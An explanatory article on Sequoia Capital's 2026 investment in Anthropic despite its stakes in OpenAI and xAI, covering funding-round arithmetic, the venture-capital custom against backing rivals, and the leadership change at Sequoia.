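# Sequoia Capital's 2026 investment in Anthropic while it held stakes in OpenAI and xAI

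## What did Sequoia do in January 2026?

Sequoia Capital is a California venture capital firm that invests outside backers' money in private companies in return for shares. On 18 January 2026, the Financial Times reported that Sequoia was about to buy shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Sequoia already owned shares in two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and venture firms had traditionally avoided backing direct rivals. On 12 February, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion and named Sequoia among its new investors.

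### Venture firms and funding rounds

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. Endowments, foundations and pension funds commit sums to a fund for about ten years and let the firm choose the companies. The law calls these investors limited partners, because they can lose no more than they put in and do not run the fund. The firm charges them a yearly fee and keeps part of any profit, commonly a fifth. Shares of a private company do not trade on an exchange, so the firm and its backers usually wait to be paid until another company buys the business or it sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), as Anthropic did in November 2026. Most investments return little, and a few very large successes have to make up for the rest. Sequoia has had several such successes. Verdict, a business news site, lists Google, Apple, Stripe and Airbnb among the companies Sequoia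 backed.

A private company raises money by selling new shares in rounds, which it customarily names by letter. Anthropic's February 2026 round was its Series G. The company first agrees on a price per share with one or two lead investors, who usually examine its accounts most closely and invest some of the largest sums. Others then join on the same terms, if the company lets them. The money goes to the company, not to its existing shareholders, and may arrive on different days because large rounds often close in stages.

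Investors in such a round normally receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. *Anthropic stock*, from the share marketplace Forge, lists a liquidation preference of 1.0 for the Series G shares. This means that if a buyer acquired Anthropic at a low price, holders of those shares could recover what they had paid before ordinary shareholders received anything.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

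All three companies are frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Singh recounts in *Anthropic* that they at first kept Claude from the public because they feared starting an AI race, and that OpenAI then started one. Claude went on sale in March 2023, some months after ChatGPT came out. Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and Musk has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

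The labs sell similar products, mainly chatbot subscriptions and paid access to the underlying model for firms to build into their own software. Anthropic focuses more on businesses and programmers. In February 2026 it reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Anthropic had over 500 customers spending more than $1 million a year. A company that uses Claude for programming has less reason to pay OpenAI for the same work.

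Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also compete for researchers, computing capacity and capital. According to Verdict, xAI had raised $20 billion earlier in January 2026, exceeding its $15 billion target. OpenAI and Anthropic were each seeking money from many of the same investors, for funding rounds that Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) ranked among the largest in history.

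Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021 and had joined several of its rounds since, as Bloomberg Law noted. It had also taken part in a $6 billion round at xAI, which Mascarenhas found unsurprising in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*. Sequoia was by then among Musk's biggest financial backers, with money in SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic’s proposed $25B megaround* (2026). It had no stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's published list of the main investors in its September 2025 Series F round included GIC and Coatue but not Sequoia.

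### From the first report to the announcement

In early January 2026, reports said Anthropic was seeking about $10 billion in a new funding round at a $350 billion valuation, with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue, an American investment firm, among the lead investors. The Financial Times added Sequoia to the reported investors on Sunday 18 January, as domain-b's *Sequoia Said to Join GIC and Coatue in Proposed Anthropic Funding Round* noted. The newspaper also reported that GIC and Coatue would invest $1.5 billion each and that Anthropic wanted to raise at least $25 billion in total at the same valuation.

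The Financial Times attributed all of this to unnamed people. Reuters reported in *Sequoia to join GIC, Coatue in Anthropic investment, FT reports* (Palyekar, 2026) that it could not verify the story and that Sequoia, Anthropic, GIC and Coatue did not immediately respond to its requests for comment.

eWeek's *Sequoia Joins Mega AI Investment in Anthropic* (2026), the fullest summary of the newspaper's story, also reports that talks were continuing, that the total could change, and that Anthropic had not yet decided which investors to admit. Anthropic expected to close the round within weeks. An anonymous source familiar with Sequoia's thinking told the newspaper that Anthropic had become so big that buying into it was more like buying a stock than making a venture investment. Sequoia, which had changed its leaders two months earlier, did not give this explanation on the record.

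Nine days later, on Tuesday 27 January, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was set to raise about $20 billion from venture firms and other investors, double its first target for that group, and to secure an initial $10 billion to $15 billion as early as that day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026) relayed the story, including that Sequoia's investment would be large. Anthropic declined to comment. Sequoia may therefore have signed by the end of January, though neither company gave a date.

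On 12 February, Anthropic (2026) officially announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC and Coatue led the round, and D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led it. Anthropic listed Sequoia among thirty "significant investors", not as a lead or co-lead.

The January reports were right about the two leads and Sequoia. It is less certain that each lead invested $1.5 billion. GIC (2026) gave no sum in its statement that day, and either firm could have changed its commitment as the round grew. If each invested $1.5 billion, together they supplied a tenth of the round.

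### What the totals included

The three totals for the round, $25 billion, then $20 billion, then $30 billion, differ because they cover different groups of investors, not because the round shrank and recovered. The difference is mainly the money that Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had promised.

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) had announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in the company and Microsoft up to $5 billion. As part of the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to run its models there on Nvidia's hardware. Two of the largest investors in the round would therefore also be major suppliers to Anthropic.

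The first Financial Times figure, $25 billion or more, combined this $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia with at least $10 billion from other investors. The second figure, about $20 billion, covered only the other investors, whose total had doubled from $10 billion. Adding the full $15 billion would have brought the round to about $35 billion.

Anthropic's final $30 billion is lower than that because it included only "a portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia money. The company did not say how large that portion was. If the other investors supplied $20 billion, the portion was about $10 billion, but the $20 billion figure came from unnamed sources, so the true split could be quite different.

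### Pre-money and post-money valuation

A private company gets a new share price only when somebody buys its shares, while a listed company's price changes by the minute. The private company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. The pre-money valuation includes only the shares that existed before the funding round. The post-money valuation also includes the new shares, so it equals the pre-money valuation plus the money raised in the round.

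Series G valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the investment and $380 billion after it. The January reports gave the $350 billion figure without specifying which kind of valuation it was, and SiliconANGLE took it for the value after the round. The February figures show that it was the value before. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) states that the $380 billion includes the money raised. The $30 billion difference between the January and February figures is therefore new cash or firm commitments, not a higher valuation of the existing business.

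The same arithmetic applies to Series F, where $170 billion plus $13 billion gives $183 billion. Forge supplies the share prices.

| Round | Pre-money | Money raised | Post-money | Main price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $170 billion | $13 billion | $183 billion | $140.97 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $350 billion | $30 billion | $380 billion | $259.14 |

An investor's percentage stake is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation. The Series G investors together put in $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, so they acquired roughly 7.9 per cent of Anthropic. (Forge also lists about $0.8 billion of Series G shares at lower prices, which raises the percentage slightly.) The round diluted existing shareholders, meaning that each now owned a smaller fraction of the company. A shareholder with exactly 1 per cent beforehand would have had about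 0.92 per cent afterwards, but the holding would still have been worth $3.5 billion (1 per cent of $350 billion before the round and 0.92 per cent of $380 billion after it).

The two kinds of valuation also explain why the January reports disagreed about what Anthropic had been worth four months earlier. Reuters gave $183 billion, the post-money figure that Anthropic had announced. eWeek and SiliconANGLE gave $170 billion, the pre-money figure for the same round. Both are correct. Several outlets described the $350 billion valuation as "more than double" the earlier one, which is true measured from $170 billion, but the increase from $183 billion is 91 per cent.

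The gain of an investor who bought in September is measured by the price per share, which rose by 84 per cent between the two rounds, rather than by either comparison of valuations. The 91 per cent rise in valuation is larger because Anthropic issued shares in the meantime, so each share represented slightly less of the company. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.30 billion shares at the end of Series F and 1.35 billion just before Series G.

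Later in February, after the round closed, Anthropic began a programme to buy shares from current and former employees, still at a valuation of about $350 billion (Gülen, 2026, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*). An article from that month may therefore correctly give either number.

### The size of Sequoia's cheque

Neither Sequoia nor Anthropic announced how much Sequoia paid in this round. Web pages that give the figure as $1.5 billion seem to have confused Sequoia with the two lead investors, GIC and Coatue. Sen (2026), in *Sequoia Capital To Join $25 Billion Anthropic Funding After OpenAI And xAI*, mentions all three firms in one sentence and in the next has "each of these entities" contributing $1.5 billion, which a reader can take to include Sequoia. Palyekar's report for Reuters and The Next Web's *Sequoia’s big bet on Anthropic* (2026) attribute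 that sum only to GIC and Coatue.

Sequoia may have invested roughly $0.5 billion in Anthropic's February round, a guess based on two later reports relayed by the Chinese business news site TMTPost. Sequoia went on to co-lead Anthropic's next round in May. *红杉资本据悉完成一轮100亿美元募资，决定向Anthropic追加投资25亿美元*, published in August 2026, reports that Sequoia's partners discussed a further investment in May and decided on $2.5 billion. *Anthropic获老股东加码，红杉资本、光速创投等拟向其IPO再投数十亿美元*, from November, puts the firm's total investment at about $3 billion and its stake at about 1 per cent. Subtracting the $2.5 billion from that total gives the estimate for February.

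The reported stake, however, is inconsistent with the reported total. At a valuation of $380 billion, even the entire $3 billion would have bought just under 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, and by May the main price per share had more than doubled again, to $589.01. Either the total is too low or the stake is too high, unless Sequoia also acquired shares in some unreported way. The first cheque may have been half a billion dollars, but the evidence for that is weak.

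## Why did venture firms avoid backing direct rivals?

Before the AI boom, a venture firm that had backed one company usually turned down its direct competitors. This mostly unwritten rule came from how early investors worked. A firm bought a large stake in a young company, joined its board, saw its confidential plans and helped it grow. It could not easily do all of that for two rivals. Investors had never agreed on how broadly the rule applied, but Sequoia gave up a $21 million investment because of it in 2020.

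### What an early investor did

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* describes the older practice of taking a big stake in a young company, advising it and sitting on its board. Accel Partners owned 11.4 per cent of Facebook when the company listed in 2012, and its partner Jim Breyer was a director. Benchmark owned 11 per cent of Uber when it listed in 2019, and its partner Matt Cohler was on the board. Benchmark's share had been larger before it sold $900 million of Uber stock in January 2018, according to Quartz's *Who are Uber's biggest investors*. These relationships lasted for years, and when Cohler resigned in July 2019, he said Benchmark had been involved since the Series A round nearly a decade earlier, according to a notice filed by Uber (2019).

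A stake of that size justified a lot of a partner's time. If the partner's work added $1 billion to a company's value, a firm with 11 per cent gained $110 million. A firm with 1 per cent, roughly what Sequoia reportedly held in Anthropic by late 2026, would have gained $10 million from the same work.

Besides supplying money, venture investors mentor founders and introduce them to a network of experts and firms, according to the economist Leccese. They also help recruit executives, find early customers and bring other investors into the next round. An investor with a board seat has a say in appointing the chief executive and votes on any sale of the company, so it sees accounts and plans that outsiders do not. An investor without a seat may still see some of these documents if it has information rights, a contractual right to a private company's confidential accounts and plans.

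### The conflicts that a second holding creates

The most obvious danger is a leak. A director who sits on the boards of two competitors learns things about each that the other would want to know, such as when a product will launch or how many months of cash remain. Even if the director never passes on a document, it is hard to advise one company on pricing without being influenced by what the other is about to charge.

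A firm that backs two rivals can put different partners on their boards and forbid them to share what they learn, an arrangement that investors call a Chinese wall. Fred Wilson, a co-founder of the New York firm Union Square Ventures, told readers of his blog, AVC, that he doubted any venture firm really had one (*Investing In Competing Companies*, 2011). He wrote that his own firm would separate the partners if it had to, but that they worked too closely together for a wall.

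The risk of a leak depends on an investor's access to information, not the size of its stake. A small shareholder with information rights has much the same problem as a director, while one with neither those rights nor a board seat has little to pass on. An investor can also learn too much without owning any shares. Founders who commented on Wilson's post complained that investors had questioned them closely about their business before mentioning a stake in a competitor.

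A venture firm can fund two rivals more easily than it can help both. A partner who knows a gifted head of sales, for example, has to decide which founder to call first, because the candidate can take only one job. In AVC's *The Perception Of Conflict Is Conflict*, Wilson compared venture investors to law firms and advertising agencies, whose clients expect them not to work for a competitor. The conflict is strongest for a director, but an adviser without a board seat has it too. It largely disappears for a shareholder who only supplies money, because nobody relies on them for anything else.

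Both companies will also need more money. Early investors often hold pro rata rights, which let them buy enough of each new round to keep their ownership percentage, and other investors watch whether they use those rights. Hunter Walk, a partner at the early-stage venture firm Homebrew, argued in *We Don’t Consider This a Conflicting Investment* (2021) that money is the strongest vote of confidence an investor has, and a founder whose backer declines to invest again can look abandoned.

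Andreessen Horowitz, a California venture firm, faced this choice when it was less than a year old. It had put $250,000 into Burbn, a location-based app by Kevin Systrom, and had also backed Dalton Caldwell's photo-sharing service, PicPlz. Systrom found that Burbn's users mostly liked sharing pictures and rebuilt it as Instagram. The firm now owned part of two companies with the same product, co-founder Ben Horowitz explained in a blog post quoted in The Next Web's *Ben Horowitz on why Andreessen Horowitz backed Picplz* (2012).

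Although Instagram was growing much faster, Horowitz concluded that the firm could fund PicPlz again, or neither company, but not Instagram. The firm had backed Caldwell to build a photo-sharing service, and he could take that as an implicit promise not to fund his competitors. It had made Systrom no such promise about photo sharing, because it had invested in a different product. The firm chose PicPlz and gave up its information and pro rata rights in Instagram without asking for anything in return, according to Techli's *Ben Horowitz Defends Instagram Payday That Could Have Been*.

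Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, which made Andreessen Horowitz's original $250,000 investment worth $78 million. VentureBeat estimated that the firm missed out on about another $100 million by not investing more, since Benchmark, which had invested in Instagram's next round, held a stake worth $180 million. This estimate is rough because it assumes Andreessen Horowitz would have gotten a similar stake, and it doesn't subtract what the extra shares would have cost.

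An investor with a stake and the means to add to it can choose whether to provide more funding, even without a board seat. That choice matters less when the investor is one of many. Anthropic had roughly 300 investors before its listing, according to a count cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Few people would infer much from one of the smaller ones declining to buy more.

If one company buys the other, the shared investor is on both sides of the deal. Suppose it owns 11 per cent of the seller and 2 per cent of the buyer. For every extra $100 million the buyer pays in cash, the investor gains $11 million through its stake in the seller and loses $2 million through its stake in the buyer, so it prefers a high price. If the percentages were reversed, it would prefer a low one. Even a small shareholder without a board seat has this kind of incentive. A board seat adds the power to act on it,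 though a director can leave the room while the others discuss the sale. The conflict can arise even if the companies aren't close rivals. Andreessen Horowitz owned part of Instagram, and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board in the year Facebook bought Instagram.

Founders may also stop confiding in the investor, even if the investor does nothing wrong. Wilson argued in AVC that a founder who believes there is a conflict will no longer listen to advice in the same way, even if the founder is wrong about the competition. He thought this was harmful because an investor's best way to improve a company was to give advice the founder would listen to. He had just turned down a founder whose business sounded to him like one already in his portfolio. The founder could not see the resemblance, even after a second investor pointed it out. Any shareholder can cause this distrust,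 but it does the most damage when the founder had been relying on the investor's advice.

### Why firms accepted the cost

Turning down competitors is expensive because venture firms rely on a few large successes to make up for their other investments. A firm that backs the wrong company early can't then invest in the rival that succeeds. According to AVC, a friend of Wilson's in the business called this the biggest problem top venture firms face. In *Coming Storms*, Walk (2019) recalled at least two start-ups that Homebrew had declined because they were close to companies it had already backed. Both went on to do better than those companies.

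Venture firms avoided backing direct rivals mainly to protect their reputations. Investors depend on seeing promising companies early, and founders will not show their plans to someone they expect to fund a competitor. Walk treated the value of a firm's reputation as the sum of all the start-ups founders would bring to it in future, which one profitable betrayal could put at risk. Wilson wrote that Union Square's purchase agreements did not forbid competing investments, but that breaking the understanding against them could still damage a firm's reputation.

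A venture firm's limited partners did not necessarily agree, since they gain nothing directly when the firm accommodates founders. Wilson admitted that his view that the founder is the customer was controversial among them. When a reader asked whether his limited partners shared his preference for reputation over the highest return, he said he did not want any limited partners who didn't share it.

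Most of this testimony comes from investors writing for founders they hoped to fund, so it probably makes the profession look more scrupulous than it was. The Instagram decision is better evidence because Andreessen Horowitz gave up the more promising company.

### Sequoia, Stripe and Finix

When the Anthropic deal became news in January 2026, the business news site Storyboard18 contrasted it with Sequoia's exit six years earlier from Finix, a payments start-up. Sequoia was then one of the largest investors in Stripe, which processes online payments, and had a seat on its board. Stripe was among Sequoia's most valuable private holdings. When Michael Moritz later left Stripe's board, another Sequoia partner joined it, Weinberg and Clark reported in *Sequoia Partner Luciana Lixandru Joins Stripe Board as Michael Moritz Exits*.

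On 4 February 2020 Finix announced a $35 million Series B round. Sequoia led it and supplied $21 million, or 60 per cent, in return for shares, a board seat and information rights. In the announcement, published by Finix's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, as *Finix raises Series B financing* (2020), the Sequoia partner Pat Grady said software companies could either build their own payments operation, which was painful, or send customers to somebody else's, and that Finix would do the painful part for them.

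Before investing in Finix, Sequoia considered its overlap with Stripe and decided that it was small. Axios' *Behind Sequoia's stumble* (2020) explains that Stripe sold a finished service and acted as the payments company itself, while Finix sold components for clients to combine as they liked. Finix's clients became the payments companies and took on the risks and profits. The distinction was real, and Sequoia had checked it with payments professionals. But it learned only after investing that ordinary merchants and software firms saw two suppliers offering to solve the same problem.

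Sequoia could have learned something about Finix's competition with Stripe from coverage of its own deal. FF News' *A rival to Stripe and Square emerges! Finix raises $35m* quotes Finix's chief executive, Richie Serna, saying that smaller businesses using Finix could keep fees that now go to companies such as Stripe. Finix may have worked differently from Stripe, but it was plainly seeking the same revenue.

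On 9 March, less than five weeks after the announcement, Finix told its staff that Sequoia was leaving because it considered Finix too direct a competitor of Stripe, PYMNTS reported. Connie Loizos broke the story that day in TechCrunch. According to Silicon Republic's summary of her report, Sequoia gave up its shares, board seat and information rights and let Finix keep the $21 million. Sequoia may have invested more than five weeks earlier, since PYMNTS dates the round to the previous year.

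Finix confirmed the terms in a statement and thanked Sequoia for acting quickly. The statement included Grady's explanation that, after investing, Sequoia had come across many small pieces of evidence that changed its view of the market, and that the decision had "everything to do with Sequoia's desire to honor our commitments".

After the exit, Finix kept the $21 million and sold some of the returned shares to other investors for another $10 million. It therefore ended up with $45 million for fewer shares than it had first issued for $35 million, which is probably why some reports call this a $45 million round. Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary whose firms took part in the extra investment, joined the board.

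The $21 million belonged largely to Sequoia's limited partners. Axios asked whether Sequoia would refund them and had no answer when it published.

It is not clear what changed Sequoia's mind. Axios understood that Stripe had not asked it to leave. Taylor, in *Sequoia walks away from $21m investment due to conflict with Stripe*, mentions that analysts had raised a possible reason, which was that Stripe and Finix had begun to serve the same client. Stripe had recently made an agreement with Lightspeed, a Canadian company that sells systems to shops, and Lightspeed was already a Finix customer.

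Sequoia went further than Andreessen Horowitz, which had given up its information rights in Instagram but kept its shares and later profited from them. Sequoia gave up both its information rights and its shares in Finix, evidently because it thought that resigning from the board would not be enough. It may also have felt that it owed Finix something, because it had sat on the company's board while holding a large stake in Stripe.

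Even so, the case is a fairly easy test of the rule. Stripe was worth far more to Sequoia than Finix was, and $21 million was a small price for staying on good terms with Stripe's founders. A firm gives up the most by keeping the rule when its early holding is small and the newcomer is much bigger, and Sequoia did not face that choice.

Finix survived without Sequoia. In May 2022 it said its system handled billions of dollars a year and that volume had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, according to Contrary Research. The same profile lists Stripe as a competitor, which supports Sequoia's later judgement that the two companies were rivals over its initial view that they were not.

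### How firm the norm was

Some firms stated a strict policy against backing rivals. Wilson wrote that his firm, Union Square, could not serve founders properly if it had competing investments, and that Spark Capital, which later led a funding round at Anthropic in 2023, took almost the same approach. Even these firms could not keep their companies from moving into each other's markets. One of Union Square's companies, Tracked.com, had become a different business called Hashable and might change again. Wilson said that his firm, as a minority investor, could not stop a founder from changing the business and would stay out of the discussion if the new plan threatened another of its companies.

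Even a strict policy required someone to decide what counted as a competitor. Union Square made five or six social media investments and about as many in crowdfunding. Wilson defended this in AVC by arguing that an investor can divide a large market into parts that do not compete, provided that it persuades the founders of this before investing.

Other investors promised less. SV Angel, which made small investments in many start-ups, promised only to protect each company's confidential information and stay out of its operations, according to a reader's comment under AVC's *When A Company Is Too Close For Comfort* (2011). Another reader replied that disclosing such a policy did not remove the conflict.

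Walk thought that most investors would say they did not back direct competitors, but that nearly all of them would attach conditions. Some applied the rule only where they had led the round or still had a board seat. Others gave a company exclusivity for a few years, or judged competition only by the products it already sold. He also saw an unstated exception for deals that were going to make a lot of money. His own firm, Homebrew, which had also invested in Finix, let founders define their competition for at least the first three to five years when it led or co-led their round. Founders in a strong position sometimes had protection written into the contract, such as a term that took away an investor's pro rata rights if it backed a competitor.

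By then the growth of venture firms was straining the custom. Firms had once invested from a single fund at a time, but many now ran one fund for new companies and another for large, established ones, sometimes under different partners. Walk pointed out that a partner with billions to invest in mature companies would not accept being shut out of a whole industry because a colleague had put $4 million into a start-up there. He expected firms to settle on a narrower rule that barred a single fund, but not the whole firm, from backing two competitors. Neumann reports a similar forecast in *VCs are Changing Their Tune on Conflicts* from Charles Hudson of Precursor Ventures, who thought that ever larger funds might end the tradition.

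Fear of lawsuits had probably also held investors back. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar, 2025) studied changes in the law that let companies waive claims against investors and directors over conflicting business opportunities. After the changes, venture firms made more investments within the same industry, and more of their partners sat on the boards of several start-ups. Companies in the same industry are not always direct rivals, so the finding is stronger evidence that firms loosened the norm against backing rivals than that they openly broke it.

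The custom still had some force when investors first wanted stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Around 2023, Sound Ventures, the investment firm of talent manager Guy Oseary, already owned part of OpenAI and wanted to invest in Anthropic. It first asked the chief executives of both companies for permission, and both agreed, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

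## Why had Sequoia stayed out of Anthropic, and what changed?

Sequoia had turned down an earlier chance to buy into Anthropic at a far lower price. Roelof Botha, who ran the firm from 2022 until November 2025, reportedly thought investors were paying too much for AI labs. His partners replaced him with Alfred Lin and Pat Grady, and about three months later Anthropic named Sequoia as a shareholder. The new leaders probably made the purchase easier. But Anthropic's revenue had also grown roughly tenfold in a year, and even under Botha the firm had bought shares in two competing labs.

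### The stakes in OpenAI and xAI

Sequoia made a small first investment in OpenAI in 2021, spending roughly $20 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Roelof Botha ousted by senior partners in internal revolt* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. That is about 0.1 per cent of the company. Mascarenhas of The Information reported that Sequoia bought shares at that valuation from other holders, in which case the money went to them rather than to OpenAI.

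Sequoia added to its OpenAI stake in later rounds, though the total it invested is unclear. When OpenAI raised money at a $260 billion valuation, Sequoia offered $1 billion and got only a fraction of the shares it wanted, TBPN Digest reports. The offer was fifty times the size of its original investment, at thirteen times the valuation.

The firm had known Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, much longer. It backed his first company, Loopt, a location-sharing app that he started as a student in 2005. He later became one of Sequoia's early "scouts", founders who invest the firm's money in start-ups and share the profit. In TechCrunch's *What Sequoia sees coming next, with Roelof Botha* (2025), the interviewer credited Altman with helping to bring Stripe to the firm. Sequoia later gave up Finix for Stripe's sake.

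In 2024 Sequoia joined xAI's $6 billion round, though the size of its contribution is unclear. Mascarenhas was not surprised by the investment, because Sequoia was already buying into dozens of AI start-ups and had helped finance Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter. In Garfinkle (2025), *Roelof Botha interview*, Botha said that he had known Musk for over 25 years and that Musk was the first person to offer him a job in America. On this view, Sequoia invested in xAI to back Musk again rather than to bet against OpenAI.

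A long friendship may explain why Sequoia bought the xAI shares, but the purchase still created a conflict. The firm owned part of two direct rivals well before January 2026. Mascarenhas pointed this out at the time and compared investors who back several labs to people buying an index fund. The xAI investment attracted much less comment than the Anthropic one. xAI was then about a year old, while by 2026 Anthropic was one of OpenAI's main competitors for business customers. Observers could also explain the xAI investment by Sequoia's history with Musk, whereas the firm had no comparable history with Anthropic's founders.

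### Why the firm passed on Anthropic

Sequoia knew about Anthropic well before it invested. In March 2023 it invited about 100 people to a private AI summit at its San Francisco offices, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Altman, whom Lin interviewed on stage. Anthropic had recently raised money at a $4.1 billion valuation, as The Information noted in *Sequoia Capital's Mighty Struggle*. By January 2026 the valuation was 85 times higher, although an early shareholder would have gained less because of dilution.

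Sequoia reportedly stayed out of Anthropic because of price. Shopifreaks' *Sequoia Capital chases AI deals at valuations it once rejected* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Information, describes Botha as sceptical of AI model builders' valuations and says Sequoia turned down a stake in Anthropic and passed up chances to buy more of OpenAI. The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise* relays a similar account from the Financial Times, in which Botha avoided Anthropic and warned against concentrating venture money in a few highly valued start-ups. Neither account mentions loyalty to OpenAI, and Sequoia's purchase of a stake in xAI suggests that loyalty alone would not have stopped the firm.

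Botha's best-known remark on the subject, from October 2025, is that "throwing more money into Silicon Valley doesn't yield more great companies". He was explaining to TechCrunch why he did not consider venture capital an asset class, meaning a category of investment, like bonds, to which a pension fund might allot a fixed share of its money. He was complaining that money was spread too widely. America had 3,000 venture firms, up from 1,000 when he joined Sequoia about twenty years earlier, and the extra start-ups they funded competed with the best companies for talented staff. The remark was about venture capital as a whole, though eWeek later quoted it as a sign of his caution about the AI giants.

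He called venture investing a "return-free risk", a play on the risk-free return that investors expect from government bonds. He said that, excluding the top 20 or so firms, the industry did worse than an index fund. He had already called venture capital overfunded on a podcast published in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

To support the argument, Botha told Garfinkle that, by Sequoia's analysis, the number of start-ups worth at least $1 billion that went public or were acquired had held steady at about 20 a year for two decades. The VC Corner's *Has Venture Capital Become “Return-Free Risk”?* compares those 20 exits with the $250 billion going in. To repay that sum by themselves, the 20 companies would have to return an average of $12.5 billion each to venture investors, who usually own only part of a company.

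This is a good argument against putting money into an average venture firm, but a poor one against investing in Anthropic. A $1 billion sale and a listing at several hundred billion dollars each count as one success, and Botha himself said that the winners had become much bigger. If a few companies produce most of the industry's profits, an investor should be especially keen to own them.

Botha's concern about price is more relevant. He said Sequoia's goal was to earn the highest multiple on its funds' money. Ignoring dilution, an investor who buys in at a $4.1 billion valuation triples its money when the company reaches $12.3 billion, but one who buys in at $350 billion needs it to reach $1.05 trillion. In early 2025, Botha thought valuation multiples were generally high, at about the 85th percentile of their historical range, and wondered whether earnings would grow fast enough to justify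 them.

Botha also liked small funds because they forced partners to be careful. He told Garfinkle about a founder who wanted $12 million and accepted $6 million from Sequoia, which doubted that the company was ready for more. In late October 2025 the firm announced a $200 million fund for the youngest start-ups and a $750 million venture fund, about the same sizes as its funds six or seven years earlier. Together they could have bought only a quarter of one per cent of Anthropic at its February valuation, so an investment in a frontier lab had to come from another part of the firm.

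Price cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Sequoia offered OpenAI $1 billion at a $260 billion valuation while Botha was in charge. He may have made an exception for a company the firm already knew, or his partners may have persuaded him. Sequoia made its investments by consensus at Monday meetings, and Botha said that nobody, including him, could force one through. He once spent six months convincing the others to put more money into a company, whose price rose by about 30 per cent in that time. Any determined sceptic among the partners could therefore hold up an investment, not just Botha.

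Botha told TechCrunch that the money and talent in AI were going into something "incredibly real". He worried less about a bubble than about start-ups whose products were a thin layer on top of a lab's model, because the labs could absorb them as the models improved. He said this had already happened to companies that sold AI copywriting. Yet Sequoia had put most of its early-stage AI money into businesses that build on such models, including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Sierra, which automates customer service. Botha thought highly of both, but if the labs took such companies' customers, a stake in a lab would have made up for some of the loss.

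### How Lin and Grady took over

On 4 November 2025 Sequoia announced that Botha would step down as "steward", its title for the head of the firm, and that Lin and Grady would share the job. Botha would advise the partnership and keep his seats on company boards. He praised his successors' "fearlessness and resilience" in a public letter, according to *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward* (Garfinkle, 2025). Sequoia referred Fortune to its letter to limited partners and the new leaders' posts on X, while a person close to the firm told the magazine that Lin and Grady were simply ready to take over.

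Other reports suggested the change was less voluntary. *Sequoia's Unexpected Steward Shakeup* (Newcomer, Dotan and Renbarger, 2025) quoted the Wall Street Journal as saying that Botha was asked to step aside after some partners raised concerns about his leadership style. Its own sources indicated that the partnership made the decision and that Botha did not set the timetable. The Financial Times, which spoke to ten people close to the firm, reported that Lin, Grady and fellow partner Andrew Reed had intervened with the support of Doug Leone, a former head of Sequoia.

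*Sequoia Capital shakes things up with leadership change* (Clark, Bloomberg, 2025) reported that the decision was unanimous and that Botha and former stewards took part in the vote. This does not contradict the other accounts, since a leader who has lost his colleagues' support may well vote for his successors. But Sequoia did not mention the vote or the complaints in its public statements. Both come from people who spoke anonymously and may have had a side in the dispute.

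Botha gave no sign of leaving in interviews shortly beforehand. When a TechCrunch interviewer asked him about succession eight days before the announcement, he named Lin and Grady among several strong partners and joked that his title ranked just above usher.

It is less clear whether the partners removed Botha because of AI. Newcomer and colleagues thought the main cause was his brusque manner, and that his failure to invest more aggressively in AI, particularly OpenAI, mattered somewhat. They gave little weight to a third theory, that he was removed for letting the partner Shaun Maguire post inflammatory political comments. TBPN Digest suggests instead that Botha may have wanted bigger bets on the labs, while Lin and Grady preferred companies that build on the labs' models. This looks wrong because it conflicts with the later reporting on Botha's scepticism and with what the new leaders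 did next.

Lin and Grady were senior partners throughout the years in which Sequoia stayed out of Anthropic. Lin had joined the firm in 2010 after helping to run the online shoe shop Zappos, and he had led its early-stage investing since 2017. Grady had joined in 2007 and since 2015 had led its growth investing, which buys into larger, more mature companies and would normally have handled a business of Anthropic's size. Both men had led Sequoia's investments in OpenAI, as Garfinkle (2025) noted in *Meet Sequoia Capital’s new stewards*.

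Grady had also led the investment in Finix and publicly defended the exit from it. Six years later, he was running the firm when it bought shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. He may have seen the two cases differently because Sequoia was much closer to Stripe than to OpenAI. It had no board seat at OpenAI, and its holding there was small, judging by the reported sums.

### What tipped the decision

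The fullest explanation from Sequoia's side still comes from the anonymous source who compared the purchase to buying a stock. The same source said the firm was "very bullish" on the idea that several labs could succeed with different strengths, eWeek reported. Sequoia published more about the technology than about the conflict. Its home page promotes *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by Grady and his partner Sonya Huang. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Someone who believes it has arrived will probably accept a high price for a company that makes it.

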